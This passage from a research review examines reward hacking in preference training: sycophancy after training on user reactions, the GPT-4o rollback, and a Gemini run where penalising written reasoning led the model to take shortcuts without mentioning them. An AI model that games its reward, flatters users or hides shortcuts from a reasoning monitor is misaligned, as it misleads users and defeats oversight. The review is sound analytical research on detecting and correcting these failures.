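When the critics repeated the experiment with roughly the same setup, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. Each trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 percent of cases. The critics then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward.

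With Llama 3.1 and truncated stories, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline in accuracy therefore depended partly on the older model or other details of the set-up, not only on the missing text. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain a policy to measure the effect.

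Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real evaluators often cannot read a long source before judging an answer. That is true, but according to the ICLR Blogposts critique, the paper never mentioned these limits. Readers took the paper as evidence about normal training, which its results on the story task do not support.

The flawed set-up is still informative about a narrower case, in which neither the judge nor the policy has the story. The judge cannot assess correctness, so it can reward only plausibility, and the policy cannot improve its correctness, so it can gain only by becoming more plausible. The furniture shop would recreate these conditions if neither its judge nor its policy could see the warranty and the delivery schedule. The critics' repaired run shows how much can change when both models have the information. The reward model had learned from general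 human preferences and surely favored confident prose to some degree, but the policy still learned to answer correctly because it could now find the correct answers and they were easier to argue for.

### Training on a single criterion

A researcher could test the furniture case with a simpler experiment than any of these, by training a policy on one stylistic criterion, such as "prefer the more professional reply", and measuring what else changes. None of the studies described here did this. They trained on general quality, correctness or long rubrics, even when they also measured other traits.

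The closest experiment is by Wang and colleagues, who added a bonus for one planted feature at a time. They therefore knew exactly what the judge overrated, and could compare each result with a run that had no bonus. In the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score fell or levelled off. They also tested the trained models on separate benchmarks for the two kinds of task.

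| Training | Following instructions | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |

Of these features, phrases of blessing are the closest to warmth. A policy that learned to add them to its health advice improved only about a tenth as much as it otherwise would have. A policy that learned to praise itself ended up much worse than before training on both tasks.

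A general benchmark could easily have missed this. On Arena-Hard, the model that learned to praise itself during training on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also be biased toward the planted style.

In these runs, the policy took up a rewarded feature and its work suffered as a result. But the bonus guaranteed that the judge would overrate blessings by half a point every time, so the runs don't show whether an ordinary judge would overrate warmth, which is what the furniture shop most needs to find out. An ordinary judge asked about professionalism might give warmth a much smaller reward, or reward it only in replies whose competence it can't assess, and the policy might then improve in both warmth and competence.

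## Observation of real systems and their writing

Developers already train commercial models on the verdicts of ordinary judges and raters, at a far larger scale than any of these experiments. They keep most of the details secret, but anyone can study how the resulting models write.

### A phrase in research papers

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The average paper contained the phrase less than once in 2019 and eight times in 2026. Among other ways of drawing a contrast, the pattern "X, not Y" at least quadrupled, but "instead of" became rarer.

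The researchers also had language models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers, which kept the topics the same.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 |

Three recent Claude models had rates between 0.72 and 0.89 on 45 of the same abstracts. AI assistance is therefore the most likely reason for the rise, though nobody knows how much of any 2026 paper a model wrote, and some authors may have picked up the style from what they read.

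Frequent use of a phrase is not a fault in itself. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. One found 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3 percent of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. Only 19 of the 138 uses that annoyed either researcher annoyed both. The annoying uses tended to contain more praise for the chosen option and disparagement of the rejected one.

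### Do raters reward the phrase?

Zamaraeva and colleagues then examined four public sets of preference data. In two, a language model had rated replies on written criteria, including honesty. In the other two, people had compared replies. The odds ratios below compare replies that contain a phrase with replies of similar length that do not.

| Data set | Rater | "Rather than" | "Instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|
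| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.31 |

These effects are small. An odds ratio of 1.37 raises an even chance of winning to 58 percent, and one of 1.09 raises it to 52 percent. The analysis controlled only for length, so the replies with "rather than" may have been better in other ways.

The effects also match the changes in the papers rather poorly. HelpSteer3's raters favoured "instead of" slightly more than "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer in the papers. "Not only X but Y" raised the odds of winning in all four data sets, but its rate in the papers grew by only about half. Commercial developers probably trained on other data, so the mismatch does not rule out preference training as the cause.

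A test with edited sentences gives better evidence about the phrase itself. Four open reward models scored each of 424 sentences from papers as written, without the "rather than" clause, and with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. Deleting the clause lowered the average score by 0.83 to 2.46 points, depending on the model. The neutral clause recovered 54 to 70 percent of that loss, so more than half of the apparent preference was for extra text. Sentences with the original clause still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than those with the neutral one, which corresponds to winning 56 to 76 percent of comparisons on the usual scale for reward models. Some of this advantage may come from the information in the original clause, because each sentence had only one neutral replacement. All four reward models belong to one family.

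Data from UltraFeedback link certain phrasings to a written criterion. Before each reply, the model received a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest, where honesty meant knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15 percent and of "not X but Y" by 34 percent, but lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32 percent. An instruction to state a level of confidence did not raise the odds of any of these phrasings.

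Because the assignment was random, the instruction caused the difference. But the models were from 2023, and following an instruction is different from being trained on a reward for honesty.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the phrase spread as a side effect of training on comparisons between single replies. A writer can seem careful by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". A rater who sees this once may reward it. The problem appears only when the phrase recurs throughout a paper, which raters of single replies never see. On this account, the target attribute is honesty about uncertainty and the correlate is a visible disclaimer.

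Some evidence supports the conjecture. In one of the labelled samples, such disclaimers made up none of the 2019 uses, 11 percent of the 2026 uses and 28 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's uses. Both annotators found them annoying more often than the other uses.

The most direct test went against the idea that preference training gives models a habit of writing "rather than". It used Tülu 3 8B, a small open model with public copies from each stage of its training. With 2026 abstracts, the model's use of the phrase fell from 0.44 times per 1,000 words before preference training to 0.22 after it. With 2019 abstracts, the rate rose from 0.04 to 0.09. Raters of the Tülu 3 data favoured the phrase only slightly, which may not be enough to create a habit, and the test covered just 91 short papers per stage. Still, it shows that preference training doesn't always produce the habit. Finding out what produced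 it in the commercial models would require their training data.

### Training on Love reactions

Meta has published both a training method and a live test for its commercial assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models for the assistant partly on a user reaction that stood in for satisfaction, with no written criterion. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. A reward model learned from a million conversations to predict these reactions.

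The researchers then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on predicted Love differed between versions.

| Weight on predicted Love | Love reactions in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
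| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. An increase of 28 percent means 28 more reactions per 100,000 replies, which a study with a few thousand prompts could not have detected. Even at this scale, the smaller increase is uncertain, because its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19 percent and the calculation treats all prompts as independent, although one user may have sent many of them.

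The replies became more cheerful, according to both a sentiment classifier and the researchers' reading, and contained more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by only 1 or 2 percent. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores barely depended on length. This result is the closest real counterpart to the furniture shop's warm replies, although the shop had asked for professionalism and Meta's users had only pressed a heart.

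In ordinary conversations, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, because people often react when a conversation is ending. A satisfied user who has finished prompts both the farewell and the heart, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't satisfy anyone. Training on hearts encouraged farewells anyway, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

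Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. On the usual scale, the larger drop of 0.25 points means that a typical baseline reply would beat a typical reply from the most heavily trained version in about 56 percent of comparisons. The share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose from 11.4 percent to between 12 and 13 percent for both versions.

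The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions, and training against it produced more of them. The link between Love reactions and satisfaction is weaker. People who gave more Love reactions on their first day were somewhat more likely to return in the second week, but that relationship was observed in replies that nobody had optimized for Love reactions. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, even though users often gave Love reactions to answers they believed were correct.

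### Traits that people's ratings reward

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured which traits grow when a model trains on ratings from ordinary people. The study was a planned experiment, but participants chose what to talk about. The ratings came from 1,500 people from 75 countries, who in 2023 rated replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so each rating again recorded a reaction to the whole reply. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on everyone's ratings together and one that adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked with both trained versions, as well as the original model and a model prompted with their personal details, without knowing which was which.

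People preferred the trained models. They chose the adapted version's first reply in 31.8 percent of trials and the general version's in 28.5 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for the original model. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits.

| Trait | Difference in trained models | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
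| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Here sycophancy means flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking means acting as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. The last column comes from regressing people's ratings (out of 100) on all four traits and length.

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each change added to the ratings: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Specific advice is plausibly part of what raters wanted, so training improved something useful but also increased two doubtful traits. Relationship-seeking grew most, although people rewarded it least. That could happen if it was the easiest to change, as the theory predicts for attributes that already vary a lot between replies.

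This comparison is tentative because a one-point difference may not mean the same thing for every trait, and the regression doesn't establish what caused the ratings. All the trait scores also came from a single language model, which may have scored general friendliness as sycophancy, even though its repeated scores agreed closely.

The trained models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters against the original model's 306. Models in the 2023 study had instructions to stay under 50 words, which were meant to limit the influence of length but evidently did not remove it. Adjusting for length considerably reduced the trained models' advantage, especially for the general version.

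Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. These simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, but rewarded relationship-seeking little or not at all. Replacing human raters with a language model may therefore remove relationship-seeking as a correlate but leave sycophancy in place.

The people gave their ratings after conversations of a few minutes, so the ratings could not measure what sycophancy does to users over months, which is what Kirk and colleagues worry about.

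### An update that users seemed to like

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

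The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Without the model's weights, or training runs that leave out one change at a time, outsiders cannot tell whether the feedback reward was the main cause or a minor one.

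OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically, so the written principle was unlikely to prevent this release.

Comparison with a control group did not reveal the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they can share the errors of the training reward, as a gold judge can. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

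*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* contains comments by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Meta's test partly supports this, since even the smaller weight on Love reactions led to more farewells and lower helpfulness. But those effects were mild, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes at that weight. The weight a developer gives a reaction may matter as much as whether they include it.

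The episode is better evidence about the limits of testing than about the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but the company recognized the problem within two days of full release. Experiments with small models also can't show what happens when people rely on sycophantic replies for personal advice, a use OpenAI said it had seen less of a year earlier.

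### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well on a task without properly solving it. Because the penalty targeted a specified fault, it was more like a written criterion than a human reaction.

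A model that plans a shortcut often writes about it first, so a mention is a good sign that the model will take one. Once the penalty covered the reasoning, the model could avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

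The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61 percent drop would come from the model using fewer such terms when it mentioned a shortcut or when it took none.

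Google also had something close to a control group, a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a much better established cause than the thumbs were for GPT-4o, although other differences between the two runs could have contributed. The experiment was small and was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not hold for larger runs. The figures for unmentioned shortcuts also omit any that Google failed to recognize from the solution alone.

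Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who tracked shortcuts by counting such terms would have seen a large improvement while signs of hacking in the solutions increased.

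## Attempts to correct the judge or the reward

Debate training adds a critic and prompt repairs add definitions, but in both cases the policy still trains on the judge's verdict. Other corrections change a reward model's training data, revise the rubric during training, or adjust the score before the policy learns from it.

### Edited pairs as training data

In ordinary comparisons, it is often unclear whether a reply won because of its competence or its warmth. Editing replies can produce pairs that differ in only one of these attributes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called Crome, which adds two kinds of synthetic pair to the recorded comparisons.

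To make the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, and the better version is treated as the preferred one. For the furniture shop, one pair could consist of the competent reply and a copy without the delivery date.

The second kind of pair attaches two answers to an unrelated question. If the question is about descaling a kettle, for example, both furniture replies are useless. Crome labels such a pair a tie and trains the reward model to give each answer a 50 percent chance of winning. This penalizes a preference for the warmer reply without anyone having to identify warmth as a possible problem. A filter then keeps only the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

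Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent. That is weak evidence by itself, since surface features can predict 62 percent of that benchmark's labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how such corrections fail, summarizes results for trained policies. A policy trained with Crome's reward model won 59.9 percent of length-controlled comparisons with a benchmark's baseline, against 52.4 percent for one trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its replies were about 4 percent shorter. When Crome's reward model was instead used to select among sampled replies, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. All these results come from one starting policy and have no error margins.

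The tie labels don't prevent a reward model from learning to check relevance first and then add points for warmth. Such a model would score both furniture replies equally under the kettle question and still score the warmer one higher under the customer's question. Only the edited pairs discourage this, and they depend on the language model's list of attributes. If that list includes "a caring tone" as part of professionalism, Crome will train the reward model to reward warmth.

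### Dropping rubric items at random

A rubric gives a policy the same targets at every step, and some are cheap to hit. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such shortcuts less dependable by leaving out a random share of the items at each training step. The reward becomes

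Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where wₖ is the weight of item *k*, sₖ is 1 if the judge counts the item as met, and mₖ is 1 if the item stays in at this step. All replies to the same prompt face the same items, since otherwise their scores would not be comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method costs nothing extra.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a gold score on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average gold score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

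| Policy and subject | All items | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the 8B science runs, the gold score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points with all items kept, 18.0 with 30 percent dropped and 16.4 with 50 percent dropped. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, so a developer who could find that peak would gain much more by stopping there than by continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has no gold score and may train too long.

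The mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random subsets, dropout only rescales a reply's advantage over the others. It also adds noise, which is largest for replies whose advantage depends on a single item. This noise should discourage a trick that satisfies one item, but if the judge scores every item partly by warmth, every subset rewards warmth.

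A variant called block dropout removes similar items together. If three items repeat one requirement and each separately has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are missing in only 12.5 percent of steps, compared with 50 percent when they are removed as a block. Block dropout raised the gold score further. But it groups items by the meaning of their text, so "greets the customer", "explains clearly" and "sounds professional" would probably fall into different blocks even if the judge scored all three by warmth.

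### Credit for empty assurances

Fan and Yoon (2026) describe in *MetaRubric* an error that dropout does not correct. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One rubric item requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the point. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*, meaning a high score for an item when the reply entirely omits the information or action that the item requires. The same error would occur in the furniture shop example if the judge awarded the point for "gives a delivery date" to the reply "we'll get this sorted for you very soon".

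The measurement used 1,000 replies that had earned credit for an item. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each, one without the required content and one without some generic statements.

| Judge | Kept the point without the required content | Kept the point without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges therefore noticed the missing content in only 18 and 30 percent of cases, close to the average sensitivity of 32 percent that Chen and colleagues found for overstated scientific claims. These figures are accurate only if GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant.

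One wrongly awarded point can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a rubric has four equal items and three replies score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A fourth reply that meets two items should score 0.5, below the other replies' average of 0.58, so training should make it less likely. If it also receives a vacuous point, its score rises to 0.75 and training makes it more likely.

In MetaRubric, the judge scores each item on whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The item earns the lowest of the three scores. An empty assurance might get 0.9 for satisfaction but should get 0 for content, so it earns 0. The method also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so that a generic answer cannot meet both rubrics.

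A second component of the reward relies less on the judge. A small reader model sees only the reply and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the reply should contain. Fan and Yoon keep only questions that the reader cannot answer without the reply. For the furniture shop, a question might be when the new leg will arrive, with four possible dates. If a friendly reply gives no date, the reader can only guess.

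Between training stages, MetaRubric gives more weight to groups of items that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor items from outranking essential ones. It also rewrites vague items, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It adopts a rewrite only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases.

Compared with ordinary training against a fixed judge, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and scores on HealthBench-Hard by 2 to 3 points. Its main weakness is that one judge gives all three scores for an item. If that judge mistakes mention of a topic for the required content, it will inflate all three scores, and taking the lowest won't correct the error. The reader's questions protect better against this,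 but they work only for requirements that come down to a fact, and a four-option question can't settle whether a reply is professional in tone.

### Penalties and subtraction

A developer who already suspects a correlate can take it out of the score directly. A *penalty* subtracts a chosen amount for each unit of the correlate, such as a fixed number of points per hundred words. *Projection* estimates the amount from data. The developer fits the score as a weighted sum of measured attributes on an evaluation set and then subtracts the unwanted attribute times its weight:

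corrected score = score − g · warmth

where *g* is the fitted weight on warmth. On that evaluation set, the corrected score has a fitted weight of exactly zero on warmth. Reweighting a judge's attribute judgments, as Cao and colleagues did, changes weights too, but fits them to labels instead of setting one to zero.

Subtraction can damage a judge that was right. For the earlier judge that scores only competence, the score has a correlation of 0.6 with warmth. The fitted weight *g* is therefore also 0.6, and the corrected score is competence − 0.6 · warmth. Under the Gaussian model with 1/β = 1, training on the original score raises competence by 1. Training on the corrected score leaves warmth unchanged but raises competence by only 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the policy loses about a third of its improvement. The correction still looks successful because the corrected score is uncorrelated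 with warmth.

An evaluation set can also mix up the correlation between score and length across prompts with the correlation among replies to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues (2025) had proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length and subtracting it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 replies per prompt. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among replies to the same prompt. Best-of-*n* compares only replies to the same prompt, so the selection depended on length as much as before, and for three reward models the preference for longer replies had become a preference for shorter ones.

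The effect on quality was small and inconsistent. In length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected reward models, the corrected models won between 48.2 and 51.2 percent of the time. Two did significantly worse and two significantly better. On school mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The test used one setting for all five models, and tuning might have helped.

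A different correction did better. It removes from the reward model's internal representation a direction that separates long replies from short ones. With it, four of the five reward models chose better replies than before and one chose worse. Lamparth and Fein helped design this method, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies with a length penalty and measured attributes that the penalty did not target. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward was an open reward model's score minus λ points per 100 tokens. They used three values of λ, with four runs each. The table also includes the policy before this training.

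| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers ranked above wrong ones by confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, but on open questions the policy gave fewer correct answers while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor stated confidence much, so the penalty caused the difference. A developer who checked quality only with multiple-choice questions would have seen nothing wrong.

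Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where a correction suppresses one correlate and optimization then changes another. Their explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models already score confident answers higher than hedged ones, so a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping hedges. Suppressing one of several shortcuts can have a similar effect in image classifiers.

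The evidence for the damage is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The policy's overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the penalized policy declined more questions. The four runs at λ = 8 also leave accuracy uncertain, with a margin from 29 to 52 percent. The penalty was also heavy, since being 34 tokens shorter was worth 2.7 points of reward, a lead that would usually win about 94 percent of comparisons.

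### What a correction can do

To classify such results, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the policies differ in true quality, and whether they differ in any unwanted attribute other than the one the correction targets.

| True quality after the correction | Other unwanted attributes unchanged | Another unwanted attribute changed |
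|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 runs count as harmful substitution. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested reward-model training on data balanced so that longer replies had no advantage. The resulting policy's replies averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and a GPT-4o judge rated them better in 25 percent of comparisons and worse in 45 percent. This is plausibly overcorrection, since some questions need a long answer, but nobody measured other attributes, so it could also be substitution.

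The category a correction falls into can also depend on the evaluation set used to fit it. Weights fitted to people's ratings may differ from weights fitted to a model's ratings, and one set might succeed where the other overcorrects.

"Changed" covers changes in either direction. If subtracting length also made replies less gushing, the result would count as contaminated success under the taxonomy, even though most developers would be pleased with it.

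### Why a fixed evaluation set cannot separate the outcomes

Developers usually check a correction on a benchmark, a fixed set of labeled texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true quality of every text.

The proof constructs four situations that look identical on the benchmark. In the furniture shop's terms, suppose a judge's score is length + warmth + professionalism, and the correction subtracts length. In the benchmark's texts, the three attributes are uncorrelated. Every benchmark result, including accuracy and the remaining reliance on length, depends only on these texts and their scores, not on which policy the developer will train.

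The correction's effect in training depends on the starting policy. In the Gaussian model, training moves the average of each attribute by Σw/β, where Σ contains the correlations between attributes across the starting policy's replies. The correction lowers the weight on length by 1, so it changes average warmth by minus the correlation between length and warmth, divided by β. Average professionalism changes according to its own correlation with length in the same way. Four starting policies with different correlations therefore give four different outcomes, shown here for β = 1.

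| Starting policy | Correlation of length with warmth | Correlation of length with professionalism | Change in warmth | Change in professionalism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If both correlations are zero, the correction affects neither attribute, and the benchmark results are again the same. Warmth falls in rows B and C, which is an odd kind of substitution. It rises if the sign of its correlation with length is reversed, so the theorem does not depend on warmth falling.

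The remedy comes from a second theorem, which shows that the average true quality and the average of each unwanted attribute in both trained policies' outputs are enough to find the category in the table of outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting policies. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changed the spread of scores, because a wider spread acts like stronger optimization.

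They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough measurements to establish a successful mitigation, though many of the corrections may work. Five showed true quality falling in some setting, although the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others, including Crome, reported better outputs from the trained or selected policy but did not track a stated list of other attributes. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's outputs.

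### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem establishes that four such cases exist but not that they are common, so benchmarks can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Such a benchmark is worth checking when a developer chooses between reward models, but a good score doesn't establish that a correction worked.

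The proof also assumes that the benchmark's texts differ from what the starting policy writes. If the benchmark consists of the starting policy's own replies and β is known, one can predict the outcome by weighting each reply by exp(score/β), as in the earlier example with five kinds of reply. This works badly when the replies that matter are rare, as the gushing replies were in that example.

On a fixed set of texts, edited pairs do not solve the problem, even though they show what the judge responds to and not merely what its scores correlate with. In the proof, the judge's formula is the same in all four cases, so perfect edits would reveal weights of 1 on length, warmth and professionalism every time, and a developer would still not know whether the policy was A or D. Edits can still prevent a bad correction. In the subtraction example, they would have shown that the judge ignored warmth,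 so there was nothing to subtract.

Trusted labels on the trained policies' own outputs avoid this problem because they measure the outcome directly. The labels must be reliable on those outputs in particular, so they can't come from a language model that shares the training judge's preference for warmth. They also cover only the listed attributes.

In the taxonomy, "lower" quality means lower than under the original score at the same β, not lower than before training. Suppose the judge's only fault was to add length to professionalism, so that subtracting length leaves a perfect judge. For starting policy D, optimizing the faulty score raises professionalism by 1.5, while optimizing the perfect one raises it by 1, because length and professionalism are correlated in D's replies. The taxonomy therefore calls the switch to a perfect judge an overcorrection. With stronger optimization, the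 perfect score could easily produce the more professional replies, since very long replies eventually stop being more professional. A developer should compare the two policies at several points in training, and compare both with the starting policy.

### Checking a correction in the furniture shop

Suppose the shop finds that its judge scores warm replies as more professional and decides to subtract warmth from the score. The manager's judgment is the trusted label because the criterion belongs to the manager.

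Before training, the shop should:

1. Write down what "professional" requires, including the correct warranty terms, a date that matches the delivery schedule and a named contact. The manager should also say whether any amount of warmth is part of it.
2. List the correlates to track: warmth, length, stated certainty, flattery, formal vocabulary and specific promises.
3. Sample 300 replies from the starting policy. The manager marks each as professional or not, and someone else measures the listed correlates. This shows how the attributes go together in this policy's replies.
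4. Make a warmer copy and a vaguer copy of 100 of them. The manager confirms each edit, and the shop records how far the judge's score moves.

The shop then trains one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, from the same starting point and with several runs of each, and saves checkpoints along the way. After training, it should:

5. Collect 300 replies from each of the three policies to new customer messages, mix them and hide which policy wrote which. The manager and the other rater repeat the measurements from step 3. At a minute per reply, the manager needs about 15 hours.
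6. Repeat the edits on the trained policies' replies, since a judge that handled the old replies well may fail on the new ones.
7. Read the 50 replies that the judge scored highest and note any habit that is not on the list.
8. Label smaller samples from earlier checkpoints, in case quality peaked before the end.

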